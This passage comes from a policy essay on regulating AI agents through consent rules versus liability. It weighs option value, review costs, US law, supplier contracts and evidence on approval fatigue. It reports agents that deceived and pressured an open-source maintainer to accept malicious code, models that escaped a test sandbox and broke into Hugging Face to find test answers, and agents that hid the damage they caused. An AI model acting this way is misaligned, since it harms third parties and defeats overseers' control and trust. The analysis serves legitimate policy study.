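AISI ran one of the tests itself, giving agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

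AISI found no resulting harm to anyone. It worked with the code-hosting platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. The messages fall into Waghmare and Sufi's top class. The code would have been far more serious, but it could not enter the project without an outsider's approval. That approval step worked even though the agent was trying to deceive the person in charge of it. AISI still describes the margin as narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being vigilant. Its own security staff noticed the activity only afterwards.

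AISI caused the incident and is the main source for it, although it also disclosed the incident itself and planned an outside review by METR. AISI says it cannot be sure when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. The test conditions were unlike those of a normal commercial product, so the incident does not show how often agents would do this at work.

In the other case, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had left a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI later reported that the models had also used a small number of accounts on other services.

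Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agent was responsible. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Hugging Face made the old credentials useless by replacing them, and it rebuilt the affected machines, but it could not undo the disclosure of the data. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI named its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

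The two companies' accounts agree on the main facts, but for several weeks outsiders had little other information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University calling on OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI brought in a security firm and two AI safety organisations to examine what happened, and later published a technical report.

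An approval rule built into the agent's own software would have been of limited use here, because the models found a way around the limits OpenAI had already placed on what they could reach. Consent rules are better suited to an agent that makes a mistake while staying within its permissions.

### Recovery and consent in a larger set of reports

The individual cases are too few to show how often people get their data back. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Among the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 23% described total loss and 17% partial loss. Another 29% described damage that took substantial effort to fix, such as restoring backups, and 31% described damage that was easy to fix. These percentages are far worse than those of Tang and colleagues,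 probably because people seldom post about mistakes they fixed quickly.

The reports also suggest how long an undo window needs to be. In 83% of the cases where the information was available, the user noticed the harm immediately. Another 10% found out later, and the rest never did, typically because the agent had leaked a secret. An undo window of a day or two would therefore cover most of the deletions and overwritten files in the sample. But harm that nobody notices rarely becomes a public report, so the true share of late discoveries is probably higher. Users also can't count on the agent to alert them, since in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

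Many of these agents had some form of control. Zhong and colleagues found that weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218 of the 290 reports. In 77, the controls covered the agent's built-in tools but not its shell, so an agent that could not delete a file with a built-in tool could still delete it with a shell command. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. Approval requests have the same weakness when they show only the command, because the person approving it has to work out what it will do.

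In Kumar and colleagues' registry, real harm occurred in 8% of the records about agents that needed approval and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This seems to be stronger support for approval, but Kumar and colleagues do not treat the difference as an effect of autonomy, because the first group contains only one attack in real use and one accident. The rest of that group are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported, nearly always before anyone was harmed.

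## Why restrict actions in advance instead of relying on liability?

A government can restrict harmful actions by AI agents in advance, for example by requiring a person's consent. Or it can rely on liability, which lets firms decide how they use agents but makes them pay for any harm. Courts handle most everyday accidents this way. The case for restricting actions in advance is strongest when nobody can undo the harm, since money paid later may not restore what victims lost.

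### The value of waiting

The economic argument goes back to two papers from 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A government that waits can still build later, but it cannot restore the wilderness once it has built. If it expects to learn more about the costs and benefits, waiting has additional value because the government can still act on what it learns. Economists call this option value, and it exists even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

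The same reasoning applies to an agent tidying a firm's storage that proposes to delete an old archive. Suppose deleting it now saves $300 in storage fees, but there is a 1% chance that a lawsuit within the next month will make the archive worth $20,000 to the firm. Deleting now is worth $300 minus 1% of $20,000, or $100 on average, so it looks better than keeping the archive. But the firm could wait a month, which costs $25 in fees, and then decide. In 99% of cases it would delete the archive and save the remaining $275, so waiting is worth about $272 on average. The option to decide later is therefore worth about $172.

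If someone could restore the archive for $500, deleting it now would be worth $295, and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if the firm learned nothing during the month, because it would pay the $25 and then face the same choice.

A pause for human approval is therefore useful only if the person knows something the agent doesn't, or can find it out. A bookkeeper is more likely to discover a fraud by phoning the printing company about a new account number than by rereading the invoice the agent has already read. An undo window preserves the option to reverse an action without delaying it.

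The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this reasoning to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Sunstein argues that regulators who are unsure how likely an irreversible loss is should be willing to pay something to keep their options open, depending on the size of the loss and what they expect to learn. Sunstein also uses "irreversible" for the loss of something distinctive that money cannot replace, such as a species. An agent that publishes a patient's medical records causes this kind of loss. US courts already treat such losses differently, in that they normally order someone to stop an activity before trial only if the other side would otherwise probably suffer harm that a later payment would not make good ("irreparable harm").

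One objection is that almost every action is irreversible in some respect, since nobody can get back the time it took. Sunstein accepts this and concludes that the principle should cover only losses large enough to matter. A severity threshold would limit a consent rule for agents in the same way.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If a greenhouse gets too cold overnight and an agent waits for permission to turn on the heating, the plants may die before the owner wakes up. A security agent that waits for approval to disconnect a server may give an intruder time to copy the files. A consent rule therefore has to specify what the agent does when nobody answers. A sensible default is the option that is easier to reverse. Heating the greenhouse unnecessarily wastes some fuel, and disconnecting the server interrupts work for a few hours. This default does not help when neither option can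 be reversed, as when an agent must either sell shares in a falling market or hold them.

### When is a review worth its cost?

The expected benefit of reviewing an action is the chance of an error, multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer catches and the cost of an error. If an action goes wrong once in 1,000 times and each error costs $50,000, the expected loss is $50 per action. A review that catches 60% of errors saves $30 on average, so a review that costs $5 has a net benefit of $25.

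If someone can undo the error for $500, the expected loss falls to 50 cents, and the same review saves 30 cents but still costs $5. The error and catch rates are unchanged, and at those rates the review pays for itself only if an error costs more than about $8,300.

These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the action goes wrong once in 10,000 times, the review saves only $3 and isn't worth its $5 cost, even when an error costs $50,000. Reviewing a particular action therefore becomes less worthwhile as agents become more reliable, unless firms also give them more valuable tasks. The catch rate matters less in this example, since at the original error rate a reviewer who caught only 10% of errors would still save enough to cover the $5.

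The calculation also leaves out the cost of delay and of mistaken refusals. If reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of correct actions, each worth $100, the firm loses about another $1 per action. If waiting for a reviewer costs the firm $25 on average, the gain disappears.

### The case for liability

A firm that expects to pay the full $50,000 has good reason to buy the $5 review even if no law requires it. It knows much more than a legislature about its error rate, its backups and the cost of its staff's time. It may find something cheaper than a review, such as holding each payment for an hour. A law that required consent for every payment would force it to buy reviews that save 30 cents as well as those that save $30. Liability also covers harmful actions that nobody thought to list.

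At a hearing on 30 September 2026, US Senator Josh Hawley predicted that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention to the development and training of these models", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

In some cases firms have this incentive even without liability, because they bear much of the loss themselves. This was true of the producers who lost their finished television season and the developer whose stock-options files disappeared. Liability matters more when the harm falls on others, such as the car rental firms that depended on PocketOS. A law that protected firms from their own agents would need a different justification, for example that firms underestimate the risk.

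Liability can fail when a firm expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes. In the example, the firm gains from the review only if it expects to pay more than about $8,300 per error, one-sixth of the harm. If it thinks only one error in ten will lead to a successful claim, it expects to pay $5,000 per error on average, and a $5 review saves it only $3. It will then skip the review, which would have prevented $30 of harm on average.

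### Shavell's comparison, applied to agents

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Regulation has an advantage when those who cause harm could not pay for all of it, or might escape a lawsuit. Liability has an advantage when private parties know more about the risk than the regulator does. The fourth factor is the cost of running each system.

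**Ability to pay.** The largest AI developers could pay for almost any mistaken payment or deletion, but many deployers are small. A one-person business with $5,000 can't lose more than that, however much harm its agent does. Agents make this problem worse because they let a very small business act on a large scale. An agent can email private data to 50,000 people almost as easily as to one. But most irreversible actions are minor, and the bookkeeper's firm could easily repay €1,840 that belonged to someone else. Limited ability to pay therefore supports advance rules only for actions that can do a lot of damage at once. Compulsory insurance could deal with some of those, although neither insurance nor a rich defendant's money can reverse a death.

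Those responsible for harm may escape a lawsuit because the victim has to find out who caused it and prove it. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken into its systems. Independent researchers linked a May 2026 attack on the software registry RubyGems to OpenAI's agents, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI has said it is investigating.

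Even a known defendant may be hard to hold responsible. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that harm from agents rarely has a single cause. Poor data, vague instructions and excessive permissions may combine to cause it, with a different company responsible for each. They conclude that legal duties should follow from an organisation's decision to let an agent act without prior review. Small losses are another problem, because few people will sue over a disclosure that took an hour of each person's time.

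Agents can also make lawsuits easier to win. Their software can record every tool call, whereas an employee may not remember what happened. But the defendant usually controls those records and may not have kept them. A law that required firms to keep logs and report serious incidents would strengthen liability without restricting agents' actions.

Of these factors, **knowledge** gives the least support to regulation. To set the right rule for the worked example, a regulator would need to know the error rate, the catch rate and the cost of recovery, all of which vary from firm to firm. Researchers don't yet agree on how to classify many ordinary tools. The firms' own knowledge is limited too. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators at the September hearing that agents' speed and volume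 of activity often make detailed human supervision impossible. Painter called for more public information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents, which would also help regulators.

However, a regulator can write a useful rule without understanding every tool call. It may know enough about a few actions, such as large transfers to new payees, where banks have long experience of fraud. It knows much less about which shell commands are dangerous on a particular company's server.

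An approval rule adds administrative costs to every action it covers, including the 999 in 1,000 that would have gone well. Liability costs nothing to administer until something goes wrong, but then it can be very expensive. A lawsuit over €1,840 would probably cost more than the sum in dispute. For frequent, minor actions, both systems may cost more than the harm itself.

Shavell suggests that society should mainly use liability for ordinary accidents, and should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. AI agents can pose both kinds of risk. An agent's mistake in a price list resembles an ordinary accident, while an agent that controls a water plant is closer to the hazards that governments already regulate.

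Governments can use both regulation and liability. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that combining them is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and some injurers never pay. For AI agents, this suggests requiring consent for a short list of severe, irreversible actions and relying on liability for everything else.

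### Liability law in the United States

No federal statute governs liability for harm by AI agents, according to Dickinson Wright, but older law covers much of it. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law on people who act on behalf of others, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it. A firm therefore cannot deny liability for an AI agent's action the way it might for the action of an employee on private business.

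Negligence law applies when someone's failure to take reasonable care causes harm. A firm might be negligent if it gave an agent access to customers' records without reasonable safeguards. A victim could cite the lack of an approval step as evidence of carelessness, and the firm could reply that it had tested backups or that a reviewer would have missed the error. The court would decide after the harm, so firms can't be certain in advance which safeguards are enough.

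The best-known case, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), concerns a chatbot's statement rather than an action. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains that a British Columbia tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Astris Law's *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026), written for Australian company directors, concludes from this and two other cases that the business that deploys an agent will most likely be liable.

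California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or claim that someone else was partly at fault, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out. The law therefore doesn't make a firm liable for everything its agent does, and it doesn't require a firm to ask for approval. If an agent pays a forged invoice, the victim still has to prove a legal claim against someone.

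Computer crime law is harder to apply to agents. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and victims with losses of at least $5,000 can sue. But a company may not have known its agent was breaking in. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the September hearing that current law has difficulty with hacking that no human intended, according to a Chinese-language report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. State law is already being tested in court, where a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case.

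A user's approval may not make an agent's access lawful. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the maker of a browser agent that had entered customers' accounts. The court provisionally rejected the argument that the agent automatically had the same right of access as the customer. The order is on hold pending appeal.

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to address the problem of intent. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate tests for operators and developers. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The federal and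 state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

Enforcement by attorneys general would help with one of Shavell's concerns, because victims often can't identify who harmed them or afford to sue. The threat of prison may also deter executives whose company could not pay for the harm. But the bill covers only hacking, so an agent that uses its own firm's valid credentials to pay a thief or delete the wrong records would probably fall outside it. The AI LEAD Act, also co-sponsored by Hawley, is broader. It would treat AI systems as products, so anyone they harm could bring a product liability claim (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

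### How supplier contracts shift the loss

Contracts often make it difficult for a business to recover losses caused by a purchased agent from its supplier. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for business customers, explains that suppliers typically provide such software "as is" and take no responsibility for its accuracy. Many contracts exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and limit the supplier's total liability to the fees the customer has paid. In some countries, these terms cannot exclude or limit liability for certain losses, such as personal injury caused by negligence.

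A supplier with such a cap would owe a customer who has paid $1,200 in fees at most $1,200 for a $50,000 error. The $5 review in the worked example would then save the supplier only 72 cents. The cap also gives the supplier less reason to make the agent more reliable, although the supplier still risks losing customers if the agent makes errors.

Anthropic's terms for individuals similarly make the user responsible for all "Actions" that its services take on the user's behalf, including manipulating software and interacting with other systems.

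Meta recently proposed blunter commercial terms, which would have made business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features (National Law Review, *Meta's New Commercial Terms*). It paused the terms indefinitely in early November after criticism, mainly of what they allowed Meta to collect from customers' websites (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). The AI clause was part of the same package, which will not take effect as scheduled (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). Under Meta's separate Business AI Terms, customers must cover Meta's costs if their use of its business agents leads to a claim (National Law Review).

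British law gives customers slightly more protection by default. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that a 1982 statute places an implied duty on suppliers to use reasonable care and skill. But this duty applies to how the supplier developed the agent, so a careful supplier is not liable just because the agent made a mistake. Contracts often replace the duty with a promise to follow good industry practice, which is hard to define for a technology this new.

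It can be reasonable to leave the loss with the customer, who chooses the agent's permissions, knows whether a backup exists and can buy the $5 review. But the customer can do little about a fault in the model. A contract between the supplier and the customer also doesn't bind outsiders, so a person whose data an agent disclosed may still be able to sue the supplier. The supplier may then demand the money from the customer.

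### Would liability lead firms to add approval steps anyway?

If liability already leads firms to ask for approval, a law that requires it may add little. There is some evidence that liability has this effect. Clifford Chance advises customers to configure agents so that they cannot trigger irreversible actions, and to require human review of anything with legal, financial or regulatory consequences. It gives this advice because customers have weak contractual protection, but it provides no figures on how many firms follow it.

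Firms also add safeguards for reasons other than liability. Railway extended its 48-hour delay after the PocketOS deletion became public, without a court order. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new controls on using Claude to take physical actions autonomously. The company attributes its annual updates to changes in its models' capabilities and feedback from customers, and doesn't mention liability. It is therefore hard to know how much of firms' existing caution comes from the threat of lawsuits.

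Liability can also encourage approval requests that protect the supplier even if nobody reads them. A supplier that fears a claim may ask the user to confirm everything, so that it can later blame the user for clicking "yes". Artzt and deVadoss argue that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it causes harm. A legal duty to obtain consent could also fail to ensure such oversight if it required only a click.

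### Contracts made by agents

If a firm's agent accepts a three-year software contract, the firm may be bound even though nobody there read it. Two US laws from around 2000, the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), already deal with contracts made by software. UETA is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" made it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

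Attribution is the difficult part, and Baker McKenzie applies the ordinary rules on authority to it. An agent has actual authority if the firm gave it permission to make the purchase, expressly or by implication. It has apparent authority if the firm's own words or conduct led the seller reasonably to believe that it had permission. A firm that gives an agent a purchasing account and a company email address will therefore find it hard to deny that the agent had authority to buy software. A private instruction to spend no more than €500 may not help the firm if the seller could not have known about it.

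The law lets people undo some automated transactions. Under UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that a contract cannot remove this right, and argues that it also covers mistakes made by an AI agent that shops for a customer. Courts may not accept that argument, since the statute refers to an error "made by the individual". Businesses can't use this right, so it would not help the bookkeeper's employer.

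Payment rules may offer another remedy. US consumers can recover money from some electronic transfers they did not authorise, but it is unclear whether this includes a purchase their own agent made by mistake. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) notes that the consumer would have to show that they received no benefit. That would be difficult if the agent ordered the right product in the wrong quantity.

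A firm that reverses a bad transaction may break the contract. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled them, and the Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether the trader who benefited had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court examined what the programmer of the trader's software knew. That test is harder to apply to a language model, which may agree to terms that no programmer considered.

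*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes that, in EU contract law, a statute should list the legal acts that people may not delegate to an agent, and that authorisation for other tasks should depend on their risk. UETA encourages caution less directly, by giving companies a financial reason to add a confirmation step. A company that shows customers the order and lets them correct it before paying has a better chance of keeping the sale.

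## Does human approval prevent the harm?

Human approval prevents harm only if the person refuses the bad requests. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant asks for permission to pay a forged invoice. To refuse, the bookkeeper has to see that the account number is new, recognise this as a sign of fraud, have time to phone the printing company, and be allowed to pay late. The bookkeeper then has to make the call instead of clicking "yes". *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, reports that effective oversight requires similar conditions, including knowing what the agent can and cannot do and seeing enough of what it is doing.

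### Tests with known bad requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people refuse dangerous requests from an AI agent. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more earlier requests.

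In the worked example on reviewing payments, a $5 review pays for itself if it catches at least 10% of errors. If it catches only 5%, it saves an average of $2.50, even though each error costs $50,000.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a firm with a live database. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have by default used an automated reviewer to check actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. The company therefore had an interest in showing that people review badly. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so even a large correction would leave most of those commands approved.

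People outside the software industry did better in a different kind of test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven. This is not a rate of harmful mistakes, because some participants may have thought the extra actions were useful. They were also somewhat selective, as 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels and 35% the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet.

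Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions that the agent asked about. Participants reported feeling in control under every arrangement, including this one, which blocked the least. A company will therefore learn little about how much control its users have by surveying them about whether they feel in control.

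Better approval requests seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine, but the agent had copied the raw invoice rows into that file several steps earlier.

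Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps approved 32.5%. A third screen gave the same facts as the log and added a sentence stating what was in the file and where it would go. Volunteers who used it approved 24%. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The improvement over the short description is larger, but the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and volunteers refused 14% of the legitimate requests instead of 8%.

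Even with the best screen, people approved about one bad request in four. The conditions made bad requests easier to catch, because half of all requests were bad and reviewers had every reason to be suspicious. A bookkeeper who has approved 300 genuine invoices in a row has less reason to suspect the next one.

### What people do at work

Reviewers appear more careful in surveys than in these tests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permission requests said they read them carefully, while a third said they skim and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeats the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

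The survey does suggest that people pay more attention to riskier requests. More than three-quarters said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 23% said they would never let it delete anything. Anthropic's usage data partly fit this. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The high approval rate for commands is reasonable because most commands are safe, and users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. But the contrast suggests that people engage more when a request is about what the agent is trying to achieve.

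A command often doesn't show what it will do. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving a command to run a setup script, for example, also approves everything inside the script. More careful users could have prevented some of the cases involving automatic approval, but the 31 cases needed a request that showed the command's effect.

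### Approval fatigue and automation bias

People who receive too many approval requests tend to accept them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason for replacing the requests. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's proposal despite evidence against it. Someone with approval fatigue may never see the new account number on the invoice, while someone with automation bias may see it and assume that the assistant has checked it. Sending fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue but may do little about automation bias.

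Both problems long predate AI agents. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of experiments with pilots and other operators, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent it. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. An agent that is right 999 times in 1,000 makes the problem worse, because the user learns from each uneventful approval that checking is a waste of time.

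Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the checking these policies assign to them. Green argued that the policies also cause harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame the person overseeing them. Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

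Green was mainly concerned with algorithms that advise officials, for example by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge can't easily tell whether such a prediction is wrong, but a bookkeeper can find out whether an account number belongs to the printing company, so approval of an agent's payments may work better than Green's conclusion suggests. Green's point about blame also applies to agents, since a firm could hold the bookkeeper responsible for an approval that the firm had made routine. Anthropic's test also shows that the evidence Green wanted is not especially difficult to collect. A firm can occasionally send its reviewers harmless imitations of bad requests and count how many they refuse.

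### Is oversight eroding or changing form?

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt the agent more often. This could mean that oversight erodes as people get used to agents. Even experienced users leave the agent alone more than 90% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users are also least involved in complex tasks, where mistakes may be hardest to spot.

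Anthropic prefers a second interpretation, that people replace approval with monitoring. New users rarely need to interrupt because they have already approved each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Stepping in less often is reasonable if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Salerno and colleagues also found that 69% of practitioners interrupt or redirect agents during a task and 52% check the result afterwards. Passi and Singh count auditing, monitoring and steering as forms of oversight.

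Some experimental evidence supports having a person watch an agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight online tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser. Summarising research on this kind of oversight, Hossain and colleagues say it helps people avoid manipulative web pages but narrows their attention and requires more mental effort.

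The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for the second reading than it first appears. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The other common reasons Anthropic listed were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most interruptions seem intended to get better work from the agent. Heavy users may also have been more trusting from the start, in which case experience did not cause all of the change.

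Even if the second reading is right, monitoring offers little protection against an action like the PocketOS deletion, which was over in nine seconds.

### How many requests would a rule produce?

Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden of an approval rule by counting the approval requests that different gates would have required in recorded runs of an agent on simulated tasks. The 1,209 harmless runs contained 8,761 calls. A gate on everything that the agent could not exactly restore would have required 1,904 requests (about 1.6 per run, or 22% of calls). Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. A gate on high-severity calls alone would still have required 1,087 requests.

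Anthropic judged only 0.8% of calls to be irreversible, so requiring human approval for those would mean about eight decisions per 1,000 calls. The table applies each rule to a firm whose agents handle 1,000 tasks a day, with as many calls per task as in the recorded runs. It assumes each decision takes 33 seconds, the median for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study.

| The agent must ask about | Share of calls | Requests a day | Reviewing time a day |
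|---|---|---|---|
| Anything not exactly restorable | 22% | 1,575 | 14.5 hours |
| High-severity calls | 12% | 899 | 8.3 hours |
| Calls that Anthropic would judge irreversible | 0.8% | 58 | 32 minutes |

The first rule would occupy two people full time, and the third would take up part of one person's morning.

The gap exists partly because the definitions differ. Anthropic's figure covers only calls that appeared to be irreversible, while the wider gate also stops refundable purchases, access-rights changes that a colleague could reverse, and any call it does not recognise.

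The agents in the two studies also did different work. About 96% of the calls in the harmless runs came from simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, where agents change bookings and orders. Anthropic's sample leans towards software engineering, where agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. Even within the recorded runs, the wider gate would have stopped 5% of calls in travel planning and 41% in a workplace messaging system. The third row of the table is therefore probably too low for a customer service firm, but the two studies do not show by how much.

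If a law required human approval for every action "that cannot be fully reversed," a firm could face a few requests a day or more than a thousand, depending on its business and how courts read the phrase. To keep the number small in every industry, including those where agents email customers all day, the law would have to name particular actions and add a severity threshold.

Receiving fewer requests does not guarantee that reviewers will be careful. In Anthropic's test, five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. In a third group of Yan's participants, an AI reviewer handled the routine actions, so people received 10 requests instead of 18. They approved 46% of the out-of-scope actions, no better than the 40% approved by people who saw everything. A shorter list does allow more time for each request. A firm has time for a ten-minute phone call about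 each of five large payments a day, but not about each of 1,575 requests.

### Anthropic's advice and a narrower mandate

Anthropic advises that it is too early to require specific interaction patterns, such as approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in this advice, and reports that business customers who use its automated reviewer complete about 25% more code changes. But the advice is also consistent with the independent evidence, including Yan's experiment and the count of requests in the recorded runs.

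The advice is less persuasive against a rule that covers only a few grave actions. In *The Interposition Problem*, a contribution to the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, Stefano Valente argues that constant confirmation leads people to rubber-stamp everything. Valente still wants the law to reserve a short list of actions for people, including large irrevocable payments and binding contracts. Under such a rule, well over 99% of an agent's calls could go ahead as before, which would remove most of the friction Anthropic objects to. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its advice to customers, which still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

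Anthropic's other objection, that approval may not make anyone safer, is harder to answer. None of these experiments tested a rare request about a large payment, written in plain language and sent to someone whose job is to check it. Results for frequent and often technical requests may be a poor guide to how that person would behave, but they also give no reason to assume that the person would do well.

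An opinion article published by Mondaq argues that the most capable agents are now too fast, opaque and interconnected for people to oversee, so only other machines can follow what they do. This is a good reason not to ask a person to judge an agent's whole plan. The argument is weaker for a payment, because the bookkeeper can check an account number without understanding how the assistant chose it.

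Reviewers can judge some actions only if they understand the earlier steps, as with the file for the auditor. Hossain and colleagues separated violations visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient, from those a reviewer could recognise only from the agent's earlier actions. With their best screen, volunteers approved 7 of 40 violations of the first kind and 22 of 80 of the second. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an approval rule would work best for actions like large transfers and deletions of named databases, where the request can show the possible harm. It would be less reliable for disclosures, where the harm often depends on what a file contains.

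### Alternatives to asking first

**Undo windows** avoid approval fatigue because users act only when there is a problem. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action before it runs, or undo it afterwards, but has not tested it. The right length for the window depends on when someone will next check on the agent. In Claude Code, the agent's median stretch of work lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. A 30-second delay on outgoing mail helps a person who notices a mistake just after pressing "send", but not someone who left an agent running and went to lunch. A bank or hosting company can offer a window of a day or two for some transfers and deletions, but few businesses could hold every customer email that long.

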